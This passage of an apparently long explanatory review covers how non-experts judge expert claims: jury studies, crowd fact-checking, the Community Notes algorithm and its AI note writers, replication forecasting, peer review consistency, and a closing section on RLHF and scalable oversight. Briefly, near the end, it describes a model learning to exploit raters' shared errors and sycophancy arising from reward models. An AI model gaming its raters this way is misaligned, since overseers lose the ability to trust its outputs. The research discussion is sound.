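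Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely. He judged 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible and two hard to defend, and he mostly blamed the failures on the lawyers and judges. In an asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The jury gave every plaintiff damages on the assumption that they would all become as ill as the worst affected. In fact the disease varies, but the defence had not called anyone to say so. The jurors reasoned sensibly from what they had heard, but they had no way of knowing that this evidence was missing.

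Mock trials have weaknesses by comparison. In the online experiments in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, people spent an average of 14 minutes on the first study and 8 on the second, and their decisions affected no real defendant. A recent experiment, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, found that the quality of the research did not affect judgements of guilt, but cautions that participants did not deliberate and had no opposing arguments or other evidence to weigh the research against.

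Still, the favourable evidence from real trials mostly concerns whether verdicts are reasonable, and a jury can reach a reasonable verdict without being able to tell good research from bad. The agreement rates don't show that jurors can spot a flawed study. Schweitzer's jurors gave little weight to whether the forensic method had been tested, even after watching a realistic trial and deliberating. Until a study of real trials finds otherwise, it is reasonable to believe the experiments on how well jurors judge research.

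### Helping jurors do better

Good evidence supports some reforms. In the DNA trial, the researchers also varied the help that juries got. Notebooks containing the experts' slides and a glossary improved understanding, as did a checklist for working through the evidence. Taking notes and asking questions did not help, although they often have in other studies. Hans suggests that the one-hour trial with two experts may have been too short for notes and questions to make a difference. She also favours having opposing experts testify one after the other, since jurors may otherwise have to compare testimony they heard weeks apart.

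Judges in patent cases often get a tutorial on the technology before the trial, and Hans proposes the same for jurors. In a small study, a video about the patent system greatly increased viewers' knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that the video favoured the patent office's point of view, which is a risk with any lesson on a disputed subject.

Other mistakes are predictable enough for an expert to prevent. Suppose a DNA test would match one innocent person in 1,000. Jurors tend to conclude that a defendant who matches is 99.9% certain to be guilty, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. But if 10,000 other people could have committed the crime, about ten of them would also match. With no other evidence, the chance that the defendant left the DNA is about one in 11. Ignoring the match because ten other people share it would also be a mistake, since it reduces the number of suspects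 from 10,001 to about 11. Hans recommends that experts show jurors this kind of calculation in a table.

Since education predicted understanding so strongly, courts could also choose better-educated jurors for technical cases. England and the United States once used such special juries. Hans advises against bringing them back, partly because educated people can be especially good at interpreting evidence to suit the conclusion they prefer. She also cites evidence that more diverse juries deliberate better.

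Courts also have to decide how to treat expert opinion that comes from software. In 2025, an advisory committee proposed a new federal rule, Rule 707, for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. Such evidence would have to meet the standard of Rule 702 if the same evidence from a human expert would have to. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth told the committee that courts can already admit AI evidence without a human expert. The other side then has no expert to cross-examine, and neither do jurors have one to question.

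The proposal has stalled. The committee above the advisory committee sent it back for revision and further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's effort to write rules for AI.

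## Crowds checking the accuracy of news

People scrolling through social media often see only a headline and decide within seconds whether to believe it. Professional fact-checkers can research very little of what people post. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports that Facebook had roughly 2 billion daily users in 2021, while there were a few hundred fact-checking organisations worldwide. Researchers and social media companies have therefore tested whether groups of ordinary people can do some of the fact-checking.

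### Judging a headline in half a minute

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople with professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, which its systems had flagged because they covered civic or health topics, looked likely to be misleading, or were spreading widely. Three fact-checkers read each article in full and researched its main claim. The laypeople, 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, each judged 20 of the articles from the headline and first sentence, and half of them also saw the publisher's web address. They spent an average of 36 seconds on each article.

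Everyone rated the articles on seven scales, such as how accurate and unbiased each one was, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one accuracy score. Everyone also labeled each article as true, misleading, false or not sure.

Each article had about 100 lay ratings, so Allen and colleagues could simulate groups of different sizes. For a group of ten, they randomly drew five ratings from people who preferred the Democratic Party and five from people who preferred the Republican Party, then averaged them. They did this for every article and correlated the averages with the fact-checkers' average scores. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each group size. Balancing a group this way cancels partisan bias if Democrats and Republicans are equally biased in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error that both share.

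The fact-checkers often disagreed with each other. All three chose the same category for only 49% of the articles, and all three chose different categories for 9%. The average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62, or 0.56 for political articles. Allen and colleagues had no better criterion, so they asked whether lay groups agreed with the fact-checkers as much as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

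Among people who saw the publisher, the average of eight ratings correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, not significantly below 0.62. With 22 ratings, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above 0.62. People who didn't see the publisher did slightly worse, reaching 0.57 with twelve ratings.

This comparison makes the crowd look better than it was, though. The 0.62 is the correlation between two individual fact-checkers, while the 0.66 is the crowd's correlation with the average of three, which is less noisy and so easier to agree with. By the reasoning behind the Spearman-Brown formula, a fourth fact-checker as good as the other three would correlate with their average at about 0.72. A group of 22 laypeople was therefore slightly worse than one professional, which is still impressive for people who had only looked briefly at a headline.

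The groups did best on articles where the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Given one article that most of the fact-checkers had called true and one that they hadn't, a group of 26 people who knew the publisher rated the first higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles the fact-checkers agreed on unanimously, and 74% to 78% for the rest.

Individuals often misjudged headlines even when their group did well. People who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of analytic thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers, and Democrats agreed more than Republicans. But groups of 26 drawn only from the more knowledgeable or more analytic half did not do significantly better than mixed groups. Selecting these people mainly saved money, because about half as many were enough to match the benchmark. Even without selection, ten ratings cost about $0.90 an article.

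### New stories from unreliable sites

In a demonstration of the wisdom of crowds, visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was one pound off. No one was trying to mislead those visitors, but as Sanderson and Tucker point out, people who write false news are trying to fool their readers, and a successful deception pushes many readers' errors in the same direction.

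*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel et al., 2021), which Sanderson and Tucker co-wrote, had less encouraging results. Each day, the researchers took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear slant. About 90 Americans judged each article within 72 hours of its publication, as did professional fact-checkers from major news outlets. The study collected 12,883 lay judgements of 135 articles.

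Godel and colleagues measured how often a lay group's most common answer matched the fact-checkers' most common answer. Random and politically balanced groups matched it less than 63% of the time, and groups with high political knowledge reached 64%. A single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers' most common answer 72.8% of the time. Two machine learning methods that used the crowd's answers reached 68%, close to the fact-checkers' 69.4% on the articles in that test.

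The choice of articles probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Allen and colleagues' articles came from a mixture of reliable and unreliable publishers, so people could do fairly well by trusting headlines that looked like mainstream news. That cue is much less useful when every article comes from an unreliable site. Essays were also easier to rank when they ranged from beginner to advanced. Sanderson and Tucker also report preliminary research in which people were much better at judging news from mainstream sources than news from low-quality ones.

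Timing also matters. Many of the articles in Allen and colleagues' study were months or years old, so some participants may already have heard how the story turned out. Goldman's novice gets the same advantage by waiting for the eclipse. Godel and colleagues' participants often had to judge stories that nobody had checked yet. They also received the full article, which gave them more to check but may have made false stories more convincing.

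Finally, the studies measured success differently. Rating a true article above an untrue one is easier than deciding whether a single article is true, which also requires a cut-off. When Allen and colleagues turned the ratings of 26 people into verdicts, the verdicts were right about 83% of the time on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% on the others. A computer chose the cut-off using some of the fact-checkers' own verdicts, so the fairest comparison is with Godel and colleagues' machine learning result of 68%. The remaining gap of about ten points may come from differences in the articles, the timing and the format, but neither study can separate their effects.

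Allen and colleagues also could not check how Facebook had selected its articles. They considered whether the company had sent easy ones to make crowdsourcing look good, but found that crowds did even better on headlines that two of the researchers had used in an earlier study.

### When looking it up makes things worse

The fact-checkers in both studies did research online. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023; printed in *Nature* in 2024) found that telling laypeople to do the same can make them more likely to believe misinformation.

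In the first of their five experiments, the researchers showed new articles to 3,006 Americans and encouraged a random subset to search online before judging. Those encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true, a relative increase of 19%. In the second experiment, 1,010 people judged one false or misleading article, then searched online and judged it again. Of those who had been right the first time, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed the article changed their minds.

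The effect was about as large when new participants judged the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checkers had had time to respond, and it was similar for stories about Covid-19. In these before-and-after experiments, nobody judged an article twice without searching, so some of the change might have come from judging the article a second time. The first and fifth experiments avoided this problem by comparing randomly assigned groups, and they also found that searching increased belief in false stories.

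In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the search results, and the increase was concentrated among people whose searches had returned low-quality information. Unreliable sites often reuse each other's stories and distinctive phrases, so anyone who searches for those phrases may find little else. Researchers call this a data void. The reader seems to have found several sources that agree, but the repeated stories add no evidence, just as Goldman's disciple adds none by repeating whatever the first expert says.

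Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sites, so it seems to have made people trust those sites more without making them better at telling true stories from false ones. Hearing an opposing expert had the opposite effect on mock jurors, making them more sceptical of both good and bad research.

Searching online can also help people recognise misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people who watched misleading videos rated their content about a third of a standard deviation less credible after searching online. The effect of searching may depend on whether reliable sites have covered the claim and whether the person searching can recognise a reliable site.

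### How Community Notes decides what to show

In Community Notes, which X (then Twitter) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, volunteers research and write short notes that correct a post or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Unlike the participants in Allen and colleagues' study, they choose what to rate, and they disproportionately choose content they disagree with. The result of a simple vote could therefore depend on which side submitted more ratings.

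Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that Twitter built to deal with this. It models each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is, like the grader's bias in Piech and colleagues' model. The two factors represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The model multiplies them, so the predicted rating rises when they have the same sign and falls when their signs differ. The note intercept is the approval that generosity and viewpoint don't explain, and it must be at least 0.40 for the note to appear beneath the post for everyone.

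The algorithm adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, without any data on raters' political leanings. Raters who regularly disagree about the same notes end up with factors of opposite signs. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative factors correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters.

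Suppose the overall mean is 0.3 and every rater's intercept is 0. Left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters a factor of 1. Ten people rate each of two notes, and eight of the ten find each note helpful.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
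| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the predicted rating from a left-leaning rater is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5), or 1. From a right-leaning rater it is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5), or 0. Both predictions match the actual ratings. Viewpoint explains most of the support for note A, which leaves an intercept of only 0.2. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters support note B equally, so viewpoint explains none of its support and its intercept is 0.5. Both notes have 80% approval, but only note B passes.

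In practice, note B would not pass yet. The algorithm has penalties that pull all the numbers towards zero, and the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the one on factors, so the algorithm attributes as much approval as it can to viewpoint. Laprevotte (*Needs More Ratings*, 2026) calculates that the intercept penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings to every note that are no better than expected. With ten real ratings, note B's intercept would be 0.5 × 10/(10 + 9), or 0.26. It would need about 36 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40. Note A would never reach 0.40 with its current mix of ratings, however many it received.

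The method handles a mistake that only one side makes well, because the factors account for it. But if raters on both sides believe a well-written note that is wrong, their agreement raises the note's intercept just as real quality would. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) adds that X limits the model to one factor to avoid overfitting (treating chance patterns as real). A single factor can represent one division between raters, but not a second dispute that divides them differently.

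Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the results on samples of its users. In one survey, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by requiring at least 84% approval, the reduction was 22%. A later survey, which tested only the algorithm, found a reduction of 26%. These surveys show that the notes were persuasive but not that they were correct, because a false note on a true post would also have counted as a success if people had believed it.

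### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The direct evidence on accuracy is good but limited. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matthew Allen (not the Allen of the headline study) and colleagues examined notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Note writers can cite a great deal of reliable research on vaccines, so the figure may not hold for political claims. *Crowdsourced fact-checking at Twitter* (Saeed and colleagues, 2022) compared Birdwatch with professional fact-checkers and found that the two agreed far more often than they disagreed.

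Some of that agreement arises because notes repeat what professional fact-checkers have written. Miller and colleagues cite research by Borenstein and colleagues, who found that notes on previously documented misinformation were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. Zhao and Naaman also found that contributors tend to build on professional fact-checks when they write about common false claims. A link to a fact-check helps raters as a sample solution helps student graders, because they can compare the note with an expert's answer instead of working out their own. Contributors and raters therefore both rely partly on professional fact-checkers.

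Notes are faster than professional fact-checks but usually still too slow. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared. According to Laprevotte, notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and historically about 80% of a post's engagement has happened by then. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts drop by 46% once a note is attached, but by then most people who will see the post have often already seen it.

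Only about 9% of proposed notes ever appear. Laprevotte examined roughly 530,000 notes that met the algorithm's other main requirements but had intercepts below 0.40. About a third of them would have passed with enough additional ratings like the ones they already had. Many had little chance of getting them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

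Some accurate notes also stay hidden because both sides must agree on a note, and a true correction may appeal to only one. The think tank R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that between September 2025 and March 2026, 8.9% of all human-written notes were shown, but only 5.7% of those about politics. In October 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims NewsGuard examined about that year's midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

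People can also manipulate the system. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Another study found that accounts could manipulate the algorithm by pretending to be on opposite sides and agreeing with each other.

### Notes written by AI

A small minority of contributors has always done much of the writing. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes, according to Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk*. In September 2025, X accepted the first AI writer but left human raters to decide which notes appear. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible notes by May 2026. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that X itself ran the six AI contributors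 that dominated the programme.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe X's own system, the Community Writer. It searches the web, drafts notes using versions of the AI model Grok, and submits only those that other models predict will do well. It monitors the ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail. In June 2026, it produced 52% of the notes that appeared, while using only 22% of all the ratings people gave. The number of notes appearing each day was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived.

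Raters seem to like AI notes. In R Street's data, 18.0% of AI notes appeared, about twice the human rate. But AI and human writers choose different posts, and humans write many notes about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly ignore. For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker had their own AI writer submit 1,614 notes and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

Politically neutral raters scored Li and Bakker's AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, especially on the right. Even so, only 13% of the AI notes appeared, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later, because X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using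 only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average intercept, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for human notes.

All of these figures measure how much raters approve of AI notes, not how often the notes are right. Contributors often tagged Li and Bakker's AI notes as neutral in tone and well sourced. Both qualities are useful, but they are also surface cues for a rater who doesn't open the links. In R Street's data, every AI note had at least one link, compared with 88% of human notes. AI notes averaged 2.2 links and human notes averaged 1.4. X also trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had previously found helpful. That training rewards accuracy only as far as raters can recognise it, and it also rewards anything else they find convincing.

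AI note writers also depend on professionals. R Street found that they mostly cited news organisations and fact-checkers, including Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok writes a draft, and contributors improve it through ratings and written suggestions.

### Use on other platforms

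YouTube and TikTok have tried similar features. Meta went further, announcing in January 2025 that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has published only about 6% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviews how the programme did in the 2026 midterms, the first nationwide US vote since the change. Some of the notes corrected politicians, but others did not check facts.

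Meta has considered introducing notes in other countries and asked its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content policies, which countries to leave out. In March 2026, the board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned of risks in repressive countries, in some elections and during conflicts. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) had suggested several factors for the board to consider, including whether a country's users disagree enough for the algorithm to work. If raters don't regularly split into opposing groups, the algorithm can't distinguish a note supported by both sides of a dispute from one supported by a single like-minded crowd. Allen and colleagues raised a related concern about balancing groups by party, which is easy in the United States because the two parties have similar numbers of supporters. Elsewhere, a large majority could outvote a minority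 on claims that concern the minority.

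## Laypeople and junior reviewers judging research

In the news studies, researchers could only compare the crowd with professional fact-checkers, who often disagreed with each other. Published research allows a better test because other scientists can replicate a study, which means repeating it with new data to see whether they get the same result. Researchers can then check people's predictions against the outcome of the replication rather than against expert opinion.

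Replication is an imperfect criterion. Researchers usually count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) compared thirteen ways of judging success on the same large set of replications and found success rates from 29% to 75%. A replication can also fail by chance. But the usual definition doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the original study.

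### Predicting which findings will replicate

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology about 27 prominent findings. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, social media and the University of Amsterdam's first-year psychology students. They read a short, plain description of each study's question, method and main result, then predicted whether the finding would replicate and said how confident they were. Two large projects had already repeated all 27 studies and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, had successfully replicated 14.

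The 123 people who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time. The other 110 also saw a Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence, and were right 67% of the time. A Bayes factor of 4.6 means that the data were 4.6 times as likely with a real effect as with none. Participants didn't have to understand the number, because it came with a label such as "moderate evidence".

The deference baseline for these figures is the accuracy a grader would reach by accepting everything the author says. Someone who believed all 27 findings would have been right 52% of the time, so people who saw only the descriptions did seven points better. They were also too trusting. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou say in *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (Social Science Space, 2020) that laypeople expected about 75% of the findings to replicate. Combined with the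 accuracy figures, this implies that they believed roughly 85% of the findings that replicated and 65% of those that didn't.

The group did much better when its members agreed. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, the researchers' own summary, ranks the findings by the participants' average confidence. Nine of the top ten replicated, and none of the bottom four did. Participants were divided on the other 13, five of which replicated. If the group had guessed at random on those 13, it would still have been right on about 72% of all the findings. But about half of the participants had seen the Bayes factors, so the group was not relying on common sense alone.

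### How researchers compare

Researchers have predicted many of the same replications in prediction markets. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if a study replicates, so a price of $0.87 implies an 87% chance of replication. One market covered the Social Sciences Replication Project, which supplied some of Hoogeveen and colleagues' findings. According to an article reproduced by The Living Library, traders expected 63% of the studies to replicate, and 62% did. They also gave higher odds to the 13 that replicated than to the eight that didn't.

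Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) report in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* that researchers' prediction markets were right about 73% of 103 findings from four replication projects, including the two that Hoogeveen and colleagues used. Comparing this with the laypeople's 59% would be unfair, because a market price combines many opinions and the 59% describes individuals. The lay group's estimated 72% is a fairer comparison, although it relies on a guess about 13 of the findings and covers fewer studies.

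Some of the researchers' success may not require much expertise. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on the results of earlier replications and got 70% of predictions right, about as many as the markets did. The strength of the original evidence is a good clue by itself, which partly explains why the Bayes factors helped laypeople.

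### Why plausibility works, and where it should fail

Laypeople who saw only the descriptions probably relied on whether the findings sounded plausible. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou think this worked because journals had rewarded surprising results, many of which were too good to be true. They mention a well-known study that found people became less religious after looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker*, a result that did not replicate.

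Plausibility can help laypeople judge a hypothesis but not how well researchers tested it, so a reasonable-sounding finding can still come from a weak study. The one failure among the laypeople's top ten was the reasonable-sounding finding that people feel worse about their lives after comparing themselves with someone respected and well liked. A fuller description of the research might not have helped, since mock jurors often missed flaws in research even when they had heard all the relevant facts.

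Social science suits judgements of plausibility because everybody has experience of people. Such judgements should be much less useful in cell biology or particle physics, where most people have no relevant intuitions, and could be harmful where intuition is wrong. For example, people who believe that the earth is closest to the sun in the northern summer would reject a correct measurement of the distance.

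Even specialists can do badly in such fields. Marcoci and colleagues describe a study in which cancer researchers, who had written an average of about 90 papers, predicted whether five experiments on mice would replicate. None did, and only 30% of the predictions about whether a replication would find a significant effect were correct. Five experiments are too few to support broad conclusions about cancer research.

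### Beginners and experienced researchers

Marcoci and colleagues also compared 88 beginners, mostly undergraduates, with 98 more experienced participants, mostly graduate students and researchers. Participants estimated the probability that claims from early papers on the Covid-19 pandemic would replicate, discussed the claims in groups, then revised their estimates. Other researchers completed 29 replications large enough to be informative.

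After discussion, 69% of beginners' estimates of the chance that a claim would replicate were on the right side of 50%, compared with 61% of experienced participants' estimates. But 19 of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who believed every claim would have been right 66% of the time. The beginners may have scored better mainly because they were more optimistic. Neither group's estimates correlated significantly with the outcomes (0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants). So the similar results don't show that beginners had reached an expert standard, because the experienced participants weren't very good at the task either.

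The choice of criterion greatly affected how much experience seemed to matter. A separate team ran a prediction market on all 100 claims in the study. The experienced participants' predictions correlated with the market's prices at 0.68, and the beginners' at only 0.35. If Marcoci and colleagues had treated those prices as the correct answers, experience would have looked like a clear advantage. On the 29 claims with known outcomes, the market was right 69% of the time and a forecast based only on the original p-values 76%, a difference of just two claims.

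A much larger programme, SCORE, published its results in April 2026. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of the 164 papers it tested replicated. Human forecasts were right 76% of the time when they came from structured group discussions and 78% when they came from markets. Those figures use whichever measure gave each method its best result, so they probably overstate accuracy slightly. They are still well above what a forecaster would score by predicting that every paper would replicate.

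### Predictions by AI

SCORE's three automated systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems partly reproduced the pattern of experts' forecasts but could not predict which claims would replicate. Their designers had built them to predict what experts would say, which is easier to measure than whether a claim is true.

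The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition for automated methods, including language models. In the first round, described in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams received information about each paper, the claim and some of its statistics, and estimated the probability that the claim would replicate. The organisers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a claim that replicates and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

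| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Difference in replication rate between the highest- and lowest-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

Median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. Teams in the second round could train their systems on the first round's outcomes, which probably helped. Predicting that every second-round claim would replicate would have been 55% accurate. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams did worse in the final round partly because they expected too many claims to replicate. Those claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour. The systems could still separate stronger claims from weaker ones, but were often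 overconfident about the strongest.

People and AI may do better together. In Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues' *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people with relevant academic backgrounds traded in markets alongside automated traders trained on 402 earlier replications. The mixed markets generally matched or beat markets with only automated traders, but not in marketing or education. Each field had only five studies, so the differences between fields may be due to chance.

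### Novice reviewers at a machine learning conference

Journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers judge whether a paper is good enough to publish. Machine learning conferences have grown so quickly that they struggle to find qualified reviewers. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested whether students could help at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

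The researchers recruited master's and early PhD students, mostly from five leading American universities, and gave each a practice paper to review. Of the 134 who submitted a review, they invited 52 to review for the conference. They chose the students whose written reviews were best, based on feedback from the papers' authors, their own judgement and an outside expert's, and ignored the scores the students had given the papers. Only 12% of those invited met the usual publication and reviewing requirements for volunteer reviewers.

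The novices then received some mentoring. They could put questions to a senior researcher, and they got examples, extra reminders and advice on common mistakes, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 took about half as much work as one meta-reviewer's job. (A meta-reviewer is a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of around 20 papers.)

Meta-reviewers rated each review from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations) without knowing which reviewers were in the experiment. The novices' reviews averaged 2.26, compared with 2.08 for the regular pool and 2.11 for regular reviewers from the same universities, so the novices' advantage was not just due to where they studied. The novices also wrote reviews that were two thirds longer and updated them more often after the authors replied. They rated their own expertise slightly lower than the regular reviewers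 did, but were just as confident in their reviews.

The novices and the other reviewers did not work under equal conditions, and Stelmakh and colleagues did not intend them to. The novices reviewed three papers each, while the others averaged 5.4, and the novices' papers matched their interests better. They may also have tried harder because it was their first conference. As with Attali's essay raters, the researchers had chosen the best candidates, so the study can't separate the effect of selection from that of mentoring.

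A highly rated review can be detailed, polite and responsive to the authors, yet reach the wrong verdict because it misses an error that makes the paper worthless. Stelmakh and colleagues did not define quality for the meta-reviewers, and they warn that some may have judged it by length. The study didn't measure whether the novices' recommendations were correct. The researchers see novices as an addition to experienced reviewers, not a replacement, and suggest that juniors could check technical details such as proofs while senior researchers judge a paper's importance.

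### How often experienced reviewers agree

It would be hard to say whether the novices' recommendations were right, because experienced reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, measured this disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

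| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The committees agreed on most papers mainly because they both rejected most of them. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

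Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about papers that only one committee had accepted. In 48% of their answers, the reviewers said the paper could have gone either way. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they said the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

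Individual reviewers agree even less than committees. If each committee's average came from three reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlate at only about 0.3, roughly the same as two comedians' ratings of jokes. Cortes and Lawrence's own model implies more agreement. After allowing for harsh and lenient reviewers, it attributes half of the variation in scores to opinions the reviewers share and half to each reviewer's personal opinion. If that were right, averages of three reviewers' scores should correlate at 0.75, well above the observed 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, which would make their opinions look more widely shared than they were.

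Agreement alone wouldn't show that the decisions were right, so Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05) among the 414 accepted papers, but rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere tended to have more citations if their scores were higher.

They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. The comparison may be a little unfair, because accepted papers cover a narrower range of quality. Citations also measure influence more directly than correctness. Still, if the scores were much help in predicting which accepted papers would matter most, a sample of 414 should have shown some sign of it.

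## People judging AI answers they could not have produced

Developers have used human ratings to train AI models, so a model can learn its raters' mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people repeatedly choose the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the original model until it writes answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also describes a simpler way to use a reward model, which is to have the original model write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

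As with X's AI note writer, both methods also reward qualities that raters mistakenly like. In the earlier example of a very large panel, shared error made up a third of the variance in the average score. If a developer kept only the highest-scoring answers, about a third of their score advantage over ordinary answers would come from that error. A model that learned which features caused the error could make the problem worse by adding more of those features to every answer.

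Raters also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings collected for this kind of training. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Harm is partly a question of values, so nobody can be certain which verdicts were right. Research on scalable oversight therefore mostly uses questions with known answers.

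### Beating the model by filling its gaps

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight methods with an arrangement called sandwiching. The model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less expert group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end.

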